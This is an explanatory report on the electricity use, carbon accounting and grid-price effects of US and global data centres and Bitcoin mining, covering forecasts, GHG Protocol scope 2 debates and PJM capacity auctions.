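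S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to American data centres at 64.4 gigawatts in 2025. If they drew that much constantly, they would use 564 TWh a year, nearly three times Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024. But Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their grid connection on average, because operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Half of 564 TWh is 282 TWh. S&P Global's figure also includes cryptocurrency mines, and subtracting the Department of Energy's central estimate for their use in 2024, about 50 TWh, leaves roughly 230 TWh. Berkeley Lab's forecast implies about 235 TWh for 2025 if growth is steady. The match is partly luck, since mines use more of their capacity than other sites, but it shows that the two sources' figures can be consistent.

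| Source | What it covers | Recent figure | Projection | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) | Probably excluded |
| Gartner | World | 447 TWh (2025) | 565 TWh (2026) | Unclear |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (2030) | Excluded |
| Dominici | 403 US hyperscale sites | 82 TWh (2024–25) | None | Excluded |
| S&P Global | US sites, grid power | 64.4 GW (2025) | None listed | Included |

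The IEA probably leaves mining out because its method resembles Berkeley Lab's, and mining machines are not servers. Berkeley Lab's better-known figure of 176 TWh for 2023 also excludes mining. It comes from the December 2024 report, summarised in MEXC's *U.S. data center power use rises; DOE/EPRI 2028–30 outlook* (2026). The researchers have since revised the earlier years slightly downwards.

The widely repeated claim that data centres use 7% of American electricity is either a mistake or based on a broader definition than Berkeley Lab's. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes the figure to the IEA. Seven per cent of American electricity in 2025 was about 290 TWh, roughly 100 TWh more than Berkeley Lab's total for data centres in 2024. But by the IEA's own count, data centres worldwide added only about 70 TWh in that year. EPRI's *Powering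 Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts the current share at 4% to 5%.

### What the forecasts predict

Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Marshall (2026) reported in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that their share could more than double. Their electricity use would grow faster than their share, to 3.4 times the 2024 figure, because other customers are also expected to use more.

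The researchers changed one assumption at a time to see how much each affected their forecast of 649 TWh. Using 15% fewer AI chips lowered it to 578 TWh, and replacing AI servers after four years instead of five lowered it to 590 TWh. The largest change, to 782 TWh, came from assuming that servers that answer requests are busier and draw more power when idle. Setting every assumption to its lowest or highest value at once gave a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The researchers consider it unlikely that all the assumptions would be wrong in the same direction, but they attach no probabilities to the range. The forecast also assumes that enough electricity will be available. Reaching 649 TWh would require about 148 gigawatts of grid connections by 2030, with 17.4 gigawatts added every year.

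This forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If the world used 950 TWh in 2030 and the United States used 649, all other countries together would use about 300, up from roughly 220 in 2024. Their use would grow by an average of only 5% a year, even though China, Europe and the Gulf states are all building AI data centres. The lower end of Berkeley Lab's range fits better, since 521 TWh in the United States would leave about 430 for everyone else. Either the IEA's world total is too low or Berkeley Lab's main estimate for the United States is too high. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States was only about 430 TWh, although the two groups use similar methods. They attribute the difference to assumptions about future chip and server shipments.

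*UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) reports another world forecast of 935 TWh for 2030, close to the IEA's 950. Forecasters disagree more about later years. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, projects 2,354 TWh by 2035, about 7% of the world's electricity. That is well above the highest of the four scenarios for 2035 in the IEA's April 2025 report, which range from about 700 TWh if AI falls short of expectations or supply problems persist to a little over 1,700 TWh if AI spreads quickly.

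BloombergNEF's forecast implies roughly ten more years of growth like that of 2025, when data centres' electricity use rose by 17%. At that rate, use would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030 and 2,330 TWh in 2035. The IEA's central projection implies growth of about 14% a year to 2030. A difference of three percentage points has little effect over one year, but over ten it would change the total by several hundred terawatt-hours.

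Some American forecasts can't be compared without more information. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports a BloombergNEF forecast of 194 gigawatts by 2035. A constant draw of 194 gigawatts would come to 1,700 TWh a year, far more than a fifth of any likely US total, so the figure must be a peak or a capacity. Within a week, Walton reported that demand would pass that level by 2033, two years earlier, according to BloombergNEF's chip-based model.

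### Why connection queues overstate demand

Utilities and grid operators also have lists of customers asking to connect, and the power requested has grown far beyond any forecast of electricity use. By late 2025, large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for more than 200 gigawatts, more than twice the highest demand it had ever served. Most of the requests came from data centres.

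Many applications for grid connections will never lead to a data centre. A developer who wants to build one may apply to several utilities and choose whichever can supply power first. Others apply before they have land, money or a tenant, because a place in the queue is valuable and has often been cheap. Those who do build usually ask for more power than they need at first. The IEA notes that operators often oversize their connections and add servers gradually.

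These effects multiply. If a developer asks four utilities for 500 megawatts each, their queues show 2,000 megawatts in total. The developer builds one site and uses half of its connection on average, so average demand is 250 megawatts, an eighth of that total. A planner at one of the utilities sees only one 500-megawatt request and can't tell whether it is for the site the developer will build.

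The best evidence on how many requests are speculative comes from Ohio Power, a utility that introduced special terms requiring large customers to commit money. BloombergNEF reports that the utility's pipeline of requests then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. Some developers with real plans may have gone to a cheaper state, so the withdrawn projects were not necessarily all speculative. But the fall shows that more than half of the requested capacity depended on requests costing little. Some of the remaining 13 gigawatts may not be built either.

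Adding up announced power plants for data centres produces similar errors. Kauf's presentation shows 47 gigawatts of gas plants planned at American data centres. Satellite images suggest that developers had begun clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the projects, according to the IEA.

### Shortages that slow construction

A data centre needs chips, a building, a grid connection and money at the same time, and the scarcest of these limits growth. If a company has chips that need 10 gigawatts but grid connections for only 6, it can use only 6. A forecast based on chip sales would give 10, and one based on the queue for grid connections might give 30.

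The IEA says these limits are why it has kept its 2030 projection almost unchanged while investment has soared. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the agency expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. But Kauf lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging, and waits can last for years. The IEA expects the memory shortage to persist until at least the end of 2027. More money pays for new factories, but it can't quickly end the shortages while every company is bidding for the same parts. The IEA therefore considers very fast growth less likely before 2030 and more likely afterwards.

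Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, which adds to the shortage of turbines. Growth also depends on investors, because construction has become too expensive for technology companies to fund with their own money. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies might cancel projects that already had chips and power.

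### Forecasts that were too high

Warnings that computers would overwhelm the grid date back to at least 1999. That year, Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated in a *Forbes* article, *Dig more coal*, that the internet used 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. They had assumed that a home computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what most did. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the internet estimate and found it was about eight times too high. Berkeley Lab later estimated that US data centres used 58 TWh in 2014, or about 1.5% of the country's electricity. Home and office computers added to that, but the total was still far below half.

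More careful forecasters also overestimated growth. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 by 2011 if trends continued, but they did not. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although they did more than six times as much computing. Servers had become more efficient, and companies were running more programs on each machine, so fewer machines sat nearly idle. Much of the work had also moved from small server rooms to large data centres that needed far less electricity for cooling. Forecasters who assumed that electricity use would grow as fast as internet traffic had not accounted for these changes.

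The most criticised forecast is the 2018 one, mentioned earlier, in which Bitcoin replaces all other cashless payments. In *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C*, Mora and colleagues estimated that Bitcoin had caused 69 million tonnes of emissions in 2017 and divided this by the number of transactions. They then assumed that Bitcoin would spread as fast as earlier technologies such as credit cards and dishwashers, and that emissions would rise in proportion to its use.

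Three groups of critics replied in the same journal in 2019. Masanet and colleagues, and separately Nicolas Houy, found that leaving out unprofitable mining machines cut the estimate for 2017 to about 16 million tonnes. The forecast also required Bitcoin to process a thousand times more transactions than its rules allow, since the network handles roughly 158 million a year and the world makes hundreds of billions of cashless payments. Mora and colleagues defended their scenarios as an illustration of what could happen if nothing changed, but the scenarios illustrate the risk poorly because Bitcoin's design rules them out.

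### Forecasts that were too low

The years of flat demand led forecasters to make the opposite mistake and predict too little growth. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, only slightly more than it then estimated for 2014. It later estimated that they had passed that level by 2018 and used 176 TWh in 2023. Berkeley Lab (2025) describes this growth as a tripling in a decade.

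Two things had changed. Companies had begun to install large numbers of AI servers, which were rare in 2018 and draw several times as much power as ordinary ones. Some of the earlier savings also could not be repeated. Moving from a building with a PUE of 2 to one with a PUE of 1.15 cuts electricity use by more than 40%, but removing all the remaining overhead would save only another 13%. Masanet and colleagues had expected this limit. They thought efficiency could absorb one more doubling of computing, perhaps three or four years' worth. They urged governments to prepare for what came next, but many people who cited their paper remembered only its finding that electricity use had stayed flat.

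Forecasters have been raising their numbers ever since. EPRI now expects data centres to take 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than its earlier scenarios. The higher of those scenarios were 6.8% and 9.1%, according to MEXC, so the old maximum is now about the minimum. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for the United States in 2035 by 83% between December 2025 and July 2026. A revision that large in seven months reflects the uncertainty of a ten-year forecast more than what happened in those months. BloombergNEF could easily lower the forecast if chip orders fell.

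Short-range forecasts have done better. The IEA's projection for 2025 was about right, and Berkeley Lab's new figure for 2028, 464 TWh, falls in the middle of the range it published in 2024. But the new figure rests on different assumptions. Analysts have cut some forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while the chips have become larger and use more power. The 2024 forecast has held up partly because these two errors offset each other, which the researchers could not have foreseen.

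## How is electricity use turned into a carbon figure, and why do the figures conflict?

Researchers turn electricity use into a carbon figure by multiplying it by an emission factor, the weight of greenhouse gas that power plants release for each kilowatt-hour. People disagree about which power plants to count. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that the energy it bought in 2025 caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions by one method and 2.8 million by another. For Bitcoin, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance applied three methods to almost the same amount of electricity and got 39.8, 46.8 and 69.6 million tonnes.

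### Counting by location and counting by contract

Suppose a data centre uses 1 TWh in a year on a grid whose power plants emit an average of 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Location-based accounting multiplies the two numbers and gives 400,000 tonnes. Market-based accounting is based on what the operator bought. The owner of a wind or solar farm receives an energy attribute certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. If the data centre's operator buys a million of these certificates, its market-based emissions are zero, although the data centre still draws the same power from the same grid.

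Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, accounting rules that two nonprofit organisations oversee. The Protocol divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel that a company burns itself, scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers its suppliers and customers. Since 2015 the rules have required companies to report scope 2 by both methods wherever they have contracts to count.

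Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet's 2025 figures shows how much two carbon figures for the same electricity use can differ. The report gives only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full examination.

| Region | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
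| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |
| World | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |

Asia-Pacific accounts for 15% of the location-based total but two-thirds of the market-based total. Google has data centres in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, where land for wind and solar farms is scarce, according to S&P Global (2026).

Alphabet also reports that 100% of its electricity came from renewable sources, which seems to conflict with its 2.8 million tonnes of emissions. It calculates the percentage by dividing the whole company's renewable electricity for the year by its consumption, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortage in another. In the market-based total, a certificate normally counts only within its own market, so a regional shortage still adds to reported emissions. Google also tracks the share of its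 electricity that comes from carbon-free sources each hour on each local grid. S&P Global reports that this share was as low as 13% in Asia-Pacific in 2025.

The choice of method can also reverse a trend. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) reports that Google's market-based scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 2% in 2025, while its electricity use rose by 37%. Location-based emissions could have fallen only if the grids Google uses had become at least 27% cleaner in a single year. Fazal's *Amazon Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) reports that Amazon's emissions rose by 16% to 80.85 million tonnes despite its purchases, but that total includes a delivery business as well as data centres.

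Market-based accounting can also leave some emissions unreported. For example, a grid that generates 100 TWh, half from wind and half from coal at 800 grams per kilowatt-hour, emits 40 million tonnes. Some companies buy certificates for 20 TWh of wind and report zero. The other customers use 80 TWh, and if they apply the grid average of 400 grams, they report 32 million tonnes. Nobody reports the remaining 8 million. To prevent this, the other customers should use a residual mix, the average for the electricity that nobody has claimed, which here is 500 grams. According to Ernst & Young's report, comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe, so elsewhere the same renewable electricity can be counted twice.

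The location-based figure is better for comparing the pollution of the grids that companies rely on. The estimate of 25.7 million tonnes for 403 large American data centres, described earlier, is location-based. The market-based figure records what companies bought, and its value as a climate measure depends on whether those purchases changed anything.

### What one more data centre adds

Both methods divide existing emissions among customers, but a government deciding whether to approve a data centre needs to know how much the data centre would add to emissions. That depends on marginal emissions, the extra emissions caused by one more unit of demand, which can be far above or below the grid average.

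On a grid that gets most of its power from dams, average emissions might be 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the dams already produce all they can, a new data centre's electricity has to come from another source, perhaps a gas plant that emits 450 grams. A site using 1 TWh would then add 450,000 tonnes, nine times its location-based figure. The opposite can happen on a coal-heavy grid that averages 700 grams. If the operator is switching off wind turbines on windy nights because nobody wants the power, extra demand in those hours causes almost no emissions.

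A data centre runs for many years, so it also affects which plants companies build and close. Analysts call the effect on existing plants the operating margin and the effect on construction the build margin. If the existing plants that respond emit 600 grams per kilowatt-hour and the new ones emit 200, giving the two equal weight means that 1 TWh of demand adds 400,000 tonnes. With three-quarters of the weight on construction it adds 300,000, and with three-quarters on existing plants, 500,000. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) asked how to set these weights. They can't be measured directly, because they depend on what would have happened without the data centre.

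### Does buying clean power add any?

The same problem arises when a company buys clean electricity. Buying a certificate from a dam that opened in 1960 adds no clean power, since the dam would have run anyway. Signing a 15-year contract with a planned wind farm can add some, because a bank may lend the money to build the farm if it is promised a steady income. Accountants call a purchase additional if the clean power would not have existed without it.

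Even the wind farm may fail this test. If wind is already the cheapest source of power in the area, the developer could have found another buyer. If a shortage of grid connections limits construction, a technology company that signs a contract may only be taking the place of another buyer.

Certificates sold separately from the power are weaker still when they are cheap. A wind farm that earns $40 for a megawatt-hour and $2 for the certificate gets less than 5% of its income from certificates, and that income will rarely decide whether anyone builds it. Supporters reply that a large, simple market lets thousands of companies put money into renewable energy, and that if enough take part, prices will rise until the income does affect construction.

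Matching electricity purchases to consumption over a whole year creates another gap between reported and actual emissions. The imaginary data centre that uses 1 TWh a year draws a constant 114 megawatts. If its operator buys 1 TWh from solar farms, the farms produce far more than 114 megawatts at midday and nothing at night. If they cover its needs for ten hours a day, solar output matches 42% of its consumption hour by hour. The other 58% comes from other sources and, at the grid average of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, causes about 233,000 tonnes of emissions, which annual matching counts as zero.

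### The dispute over hourly matching

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed to close that gap. The draft described in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) would require large organisations to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour. A deliverability rule would also require the clean power to come from somewhere that could plausibly supply the place where the company uses electricity. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, companies without hourly data could use standard load profiles, and a legacy clause would protect some existing contracts.

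Electricity without a matching certificate would be assigned the emission rate of the residual mix or, where none exists, a rate for fossil fuels. This could raise reported emissions sharply. If the imaginary data centre had to apply a rate of 800 grams per kilowatt-hour to the 58% of its electricity that is unmatched, its market-based emissions would rise from zero to about 467,000 tonnes, more than its location-based figure.

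Technology companies disagree about how detailed carbon accounting should be. Kitco (2026) reported in May that Google and Microsoft were leading the companies that want more detail, to encourage purchases of carbon-free power around the clock. In 2025, Google had already begun using certificates that record the hour of generation, according to Trellis.

A group that includes Meta, Amazon and Salesforce favours impact accounting, which would credit companies for the emissions that their purchases prevent anywhere in the world. A solar farm that replaces coal power at 800 grams per kilowatt-hour would earn four times as much credit as one that replaces a mix of sources at 200 grams. This directs money to the dirtiest grids, where it can prevent the most emissions. But the credit depends on an estimate of marginal emissions, and a company could claim it while its own data centre ran on gas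 at night.

Other companies object to the cost and difficulty. ESG Today reported that Apple, Amazon and the equipment maker Schneider Electric were among those that asked for hourly matching and deliverability to be optional. A manager at the clothing company Patagonia predicted "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy" and doubted that suppliers could comply (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

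The consultation, which closed in January 2026, drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Only 22% of respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the result mostly reflects the views of those who would have to comply. Nonprofit groups and academics were about evenly split.

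Some critics think the draft is too weak. The *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol’s Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026) argues that almost all the studies behind the proposal tested matching by hour, matching by place and additionality together. The draft keeps only the first two. This is a serious objection, because a company could meet the new rules with hourly certificates from an old nuclear plant or dam without adding any clean power. Hourly matching would make the company's claim more accurate but wouldn't necessarily cut emissions.

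WattTime, a nonprofit that promotes impact accounting, has made a similar case in *Experts warn GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting proposal focuses on accuracy*. Apple and Meta, among others, funded or supported WattTime's research, although most of the money came from elsewhere.

In a July 2026 straw poll, a large majority of the Protocol's standards board supported developing two separate market-based measures as a compromise (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would reflect the view that purchases cut emissions only if they meet tests of time, place and additionality. The other would keep annual matching and wide or unlimited geographical boundaries. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. Two measures would at least stop companies from making the same claim for very different purchases, but a company free to choose between them would probably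 advertise the lower number.

None of this will take effect soon. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to merge its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization, consult again in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the merged rules in the last quarter of 2028. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has acted sooner, but only partly. Trellis reports that the initiative's new standard makes hourly matching optional for now. The standard will still require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

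### Gas turbines and hardware

Burning gas on site moves a data centre's emissions from scope 2 to scope 1, where renewable certificates can't cancel them. Alphabet's scope 1 emissions were only 86,100 tonnes in 2025, but Kitco reports that Meta and Amazon are commissioning gas-fired capacity for new data centres. If another company owns the turbines and sells the power, the emissions stay in the data centre's scope 2, so two otherwise identical sites can have different scope 1 and scope 2 figures.

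On-site gas generation at data centres could soon affect the climate as much as Bitcoin does. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of it by 2030. If these plants ran at half capacity on average and emitted 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would release about 33 to 59 million tonnes a year. This estimate excludes methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, which companies normally classify as scope 3 emissions.

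Making the equipment and buildings causes emissions too. Alphabet reports 9.0 million tonnes for servers, network equipment, buildings and other capital goods, a figure that includes a small amount from customers using its products. This is more than three times its market-based scope 2 emissions but only about 60% of its location-based scope 2 emissions, so whether capital goods or electricity appears to be the larger source depends on the accounting method. The capital goods figure is less certain than the electricity figures because Alphabet used supplier data for only about 7% of it and estimated the rest from models, averages and spending.

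Certificates also affect this figure. NewClimate Institute (2026) says the Protocol's current guidelines require location-based accounting in scope 3, but that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft use certificates and market-based accounting there. Ernst & Young's report confirms that Alphabet uses its hardware suppliers' market-based emissions where it can. A chip factory that runs on coal power but buys certificates can therefore make a server look cleaner than it is. ESG Dive reports that Google also leaves some of Alphabet's purchases out of the emissions it counts towards its climate goals.

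Life-cycle studies add up the emissions from making, running and discarding equipment. The French developer Mistral published one for its Large 2 model in July 2025 and estimated emissions of 20,400 tonnes for training and 18 months of use. About 85% came from the computing itself and the rest from sources such as making servers.

As with BLOOM, hardware makes up a larger share of emissions where electricity is cleaner. If the imaginary data centre's equipment accounts for 60,000 tonnes a year over its lifetime, it adds 15% to the 400,000 tonnes from electricity. On a grid at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cause 50,000 tonnes, and the hardware would be the larger source. For Bitcoin mining, by contrast, Cambridge's researchers cite estimates that everything except electricity causes less than 1% of the effect on the climate.

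### What Bitcoin mining emits

Mining companies rarely publish emissions reports, so researchers have to work out where miners are and what generates their power. The three Cambridge results for June 2024 show how much the carbon figure depends on the answers.

| Source of the electricity mix | Low-carbon share | Grams per kWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' internet addresses, last updated in January 2022 | 37.6% | 507 | 69.6 |
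| Grid averages where surveyed firms operate | 47.9% | 339 | 46.8 |
| Power sources that surveyed firms reported | 52.4% | 288 | 39.8 |

Old data explains most of the gap between the highest and lowest figures. Coal's share of the electricity is 37% when estimated from internet addresses, but 14% when estimated from the locations in the survey. The researchers believe that mining had moved a great deal since early 2022, so 69.6 million tonnes is probably too high.

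The gap between 46.8 and 39.8 million tonnes arises because miners reported using more hydropower and wind, and less coal and nuclear power, than the average for their grids. Some of this is plausible, since miners look for cheap electricity and often settle near dams and wind farms. But a miner that draws from the grid gets the same mix as its neighbours, even beside a wind farm, and only 8.1% of miners' power came from off-grid sources.

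Few of the firms could prove a claim to the cleaner power. Of the 34 that said they were taking steps to reduce their climate impact, only about a fifth reported buying certificates, though the researchers caution that their question may have missed certificates obtained in other ways. If a firm lacks the certificates, the wind farm's owner may have sold them to another company, which would count the same electricity as its own. Unless miners can show they hold the certificates, the location-based 46.8 million tonnes is the safer figure for power from the grid.

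The estimate is also uncertain because the survey covered only about half of the network. If the rest used electricity with a carbon intensity of 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, which the survey does not rule out, the network's emissions would be about 55 million tonnes instead of 39.8 million.

The second edition's early results, reported by The Energy Mag, put emissions at 48 million tonnes on 190 TWh for December 2025. Total emissions rose by 20%, but emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 288 grams to about 253 as the low-carbon share rose to 59.4% and hydropower overtook gas as the largest source. At the old rate, 190 TWh would have caused nearly 55 million tonnes, about 7 million more. Some of that difference may come from better coverage of Ethiopia, where a huge new dam supplies miners.

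### Does mining help renewable energy?

Supporters of mining argue that it helps wind and solar power, and this holds for miners who run only when there is a surplus, because they buy electricity that would otherwise go to waste and the extra income encourages developers to build more. But few owners can afford to run this way, since a site that ran for 1,000 surplus hours a year would leave its machines idle for 89% of the time. A miner who runs almost constantly also draws power on calm nights, when gas or coal plants may supply the extra demand.

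Miners switch off when power is scarce, which can keep the dirtiest plants from running. Cambridge's researchers estimate that miners gave up 888 gigawatt-hours this way in 2023, less than 1% of the electricity they used. Switching off therefore probably has little effect on yearly emissions, even if it helps the grid in an emergency. A survey of miners can't show whether their payments lead to more wind farms, which is the same question of additionality that technology companies face.

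The claim about methane has a firmer physical basis. Oil wells often release natural gas that is too far from a pipeline to sell, and their owners burn it in flares. Natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet more than 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years. In airborne measurements over American oil and gas fields, flares destroyed an average of 91.1% of the methane, less than the 98% that engineers usually assume. A miner can burn the gas in an engine instead and use the electricity.

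For every 100 tonnes of methane it receives, a flare that destroys 91.1% lets 8.9 tonnes escape. Together with the carbon dioxide from burning the rest, this causes as much warming over 20 years as about 960 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The equivalent is about 430 tonnes for a flare that destroys 98% and about 280 tonnes for an engine that destroys 99.9%, nearly all of it carbon dioxide from burning the gas. The 99.9% figure matches what Crusoe, which builds such systems, reports for its own equipment, and a badly maintained engine could do worse.

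The use of flare gas is too rare to change the industry's total much. Only 6.8% of the surveyed firms used it, and it supplied about 3.3% of the network's power. If the gas would have burned anyway, treating that power as carbon-free lowers the estimate of 39.8 million tonnes by 2.2 million. Better combustion lowers it by another 0.3 to 4.7 million, depending on how well the flares worked and whether the calculation covers 20 years or 100. With the largest reduction, the estimate is still 32.9 million tonnes.

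Even these savings depend on whether the flaring would have continued without the miner. If a regulator was about to ban flaring, or the oil company would have built a pipeline, the miner prevented much less of the emissions. And if money from mining keeps open an oil well that would otherwise have closed, emissions could rise.

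## What does this electricity use cost other people?

Muller estimates that power plants supplying American data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, did $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. Climate damage makes up about $20 billion of this and air pollution the other $4.6 billion. Data centres have also added billions of dollars a year to the cost of securing enough power plants in the eastern United States. The two costs shouldn't be added together, because the damage is a loss to society, while much of the extra spending on power plants is a transfer from customers to the plants' owners.

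### How a large customer changes other people's bills

A new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires and sells 10 TWh, so the wires cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 1 TWh over the same wires, the cost falls to 9.1 cents for everyone. But if the utility has to spend an extra $200 million a year on new lines to serve it, the cost rises to 10.9 cents. Existing customers gain only if the new lines cost less than $100 million a year.

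A large customer can also raise prices by making power plants scarce. Some regions have a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant selected receives the highest price that any of them bid. Suppose the grid needs 140 gigawatts and the highest selected bid is $100 per megawatt per day. Customers pay $14 million a day. If data centres raise the need to 142 gigawatts and the extra plants bid $300, the total rises to $42.6 million. The data centres pay $0.6 million of that, and everyone else pays $28 million a day more for the same plants as before.

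### The PJM auctions

Something similar has happened at PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, the price that electricity suppliers pay for capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 the following year, and then to about $330. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity, the supplier's annual cost would have risen from $32 to about $360.

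In July 2026, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for the year beginning in June 2028 at $325, the highest price federal regulators allowed. Utilities that arrange their own supply added 10,864 megawatts, but the total was 6,831 megawatts, or about 4%, short of the requirement. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, explains that this leaves PJM below its reliability standard of one shortage in ten years. Customers will pay more than ten times the 2024 price and still face a higher risk of blackouts.

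PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centres by recalculating each auction without their demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total, or 46%.

Most of the effect came from data centres that don't exist yet. In the auction before the latest one, forecasts of unbuilt data centres raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4%, according to the monitor's findings as reported in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Developers' speculative requests, described earlier, can therefore raise bills even if nobody builds anything. The monitor's figures imply that all data centres, built and unbuilt, cost customers about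 $23 billion over three years. The association's headline wrongly attributes $47 billion to the forecasts alone, which is roughly what all the capacity in those three auctions cost.

The auction totals also overstate what customers pay, as the American Public Power Association points out, because many utilities own power plants or have contracts at other prices. However, the totals don't show the full effect of data centres, because once the price reaches the cap, further demand adds to the shortage instead of the price. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. But PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that a cap can discourage investment in new plants, so some of the saving may be offset by reduced supply later.

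Data centres are only one cause of the high prices. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the previous shortage to both data-centre demand and global supply-chain problems. The New Jersey regulator adds that investors hesitate to build plants because they don't know how much data-centre demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. If developers could build plants quickly, high prices would attract new supply and then fall. The monitor calculated only what the same auction would have cost without data centres.

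### Evidence from retail prices

Studies disagree on whether growing demand raises retail electricity prices. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) compared 48 states between 2019 and 2024. After accounting for other influences such as gas prices, rooftop solar and California's wildfire costs, they found that a 10% increase in demand was associated with an average price fall of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation. They think this is because utilities were spending mostly on repairing and replacing old wires, and extra sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours.

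This is good evidence that growth in demand doesn't always raise prices, but it is of little use for judging the present shortage, because the study ended in 2024 and PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. The study also covered demand of every kind. The fall in household prices alone was smaller and not statistically significant. Commercial customers led the growth in demand, and the researchers note that utilities tended to divide their costs in ways that favoured large customers.

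Two studies have looked at data centres specifically. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, tracked counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Retail electricity prices rose by about 5%. They could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to match the county, and they consider this estimate less certain than their other results.

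Companies also choose places with cheap power or fast growth, which makes such comparisons difficult. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem using data from 1995 to 2020. They predicted each county's data-centre growth from its distance to old fibre-optic routes and its college-educated population in 1980, combined with growth in data centres abroad. Electricity prices rose more in counties with higher predicted growth. But when they compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect shrank by about nine-tenths and was indistinguishable from zero.

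One plausible explanation is that data centres grew in states where prices were rising for other reasons. Another is that utilities spread the costs across whole states, which would hide them from a comparison within a state. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so neither the 5% estimate nor the lower prices in growing states is a sound basis for forecasting the effect of the far larger sites now under construction. Whether households gain or lose depends largely on spare capacity and on the rules that assign grid costs.

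### Mining in upstate New York

The effect of cryptocurrency mining on local electricity prices is easier to isolate, because miners use more power when the bitcoin price rises, and that price moves for reasons unrelated to a town's weather or economy. In *When cryptomining comes to town*, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) used these movements to estimate how mining affected electricity prices in upstate New York and how households and small businesses responded. From these estimates, they calculated that mining added $204 million a year to households' electricity bills and $92 million to those of small businesses.

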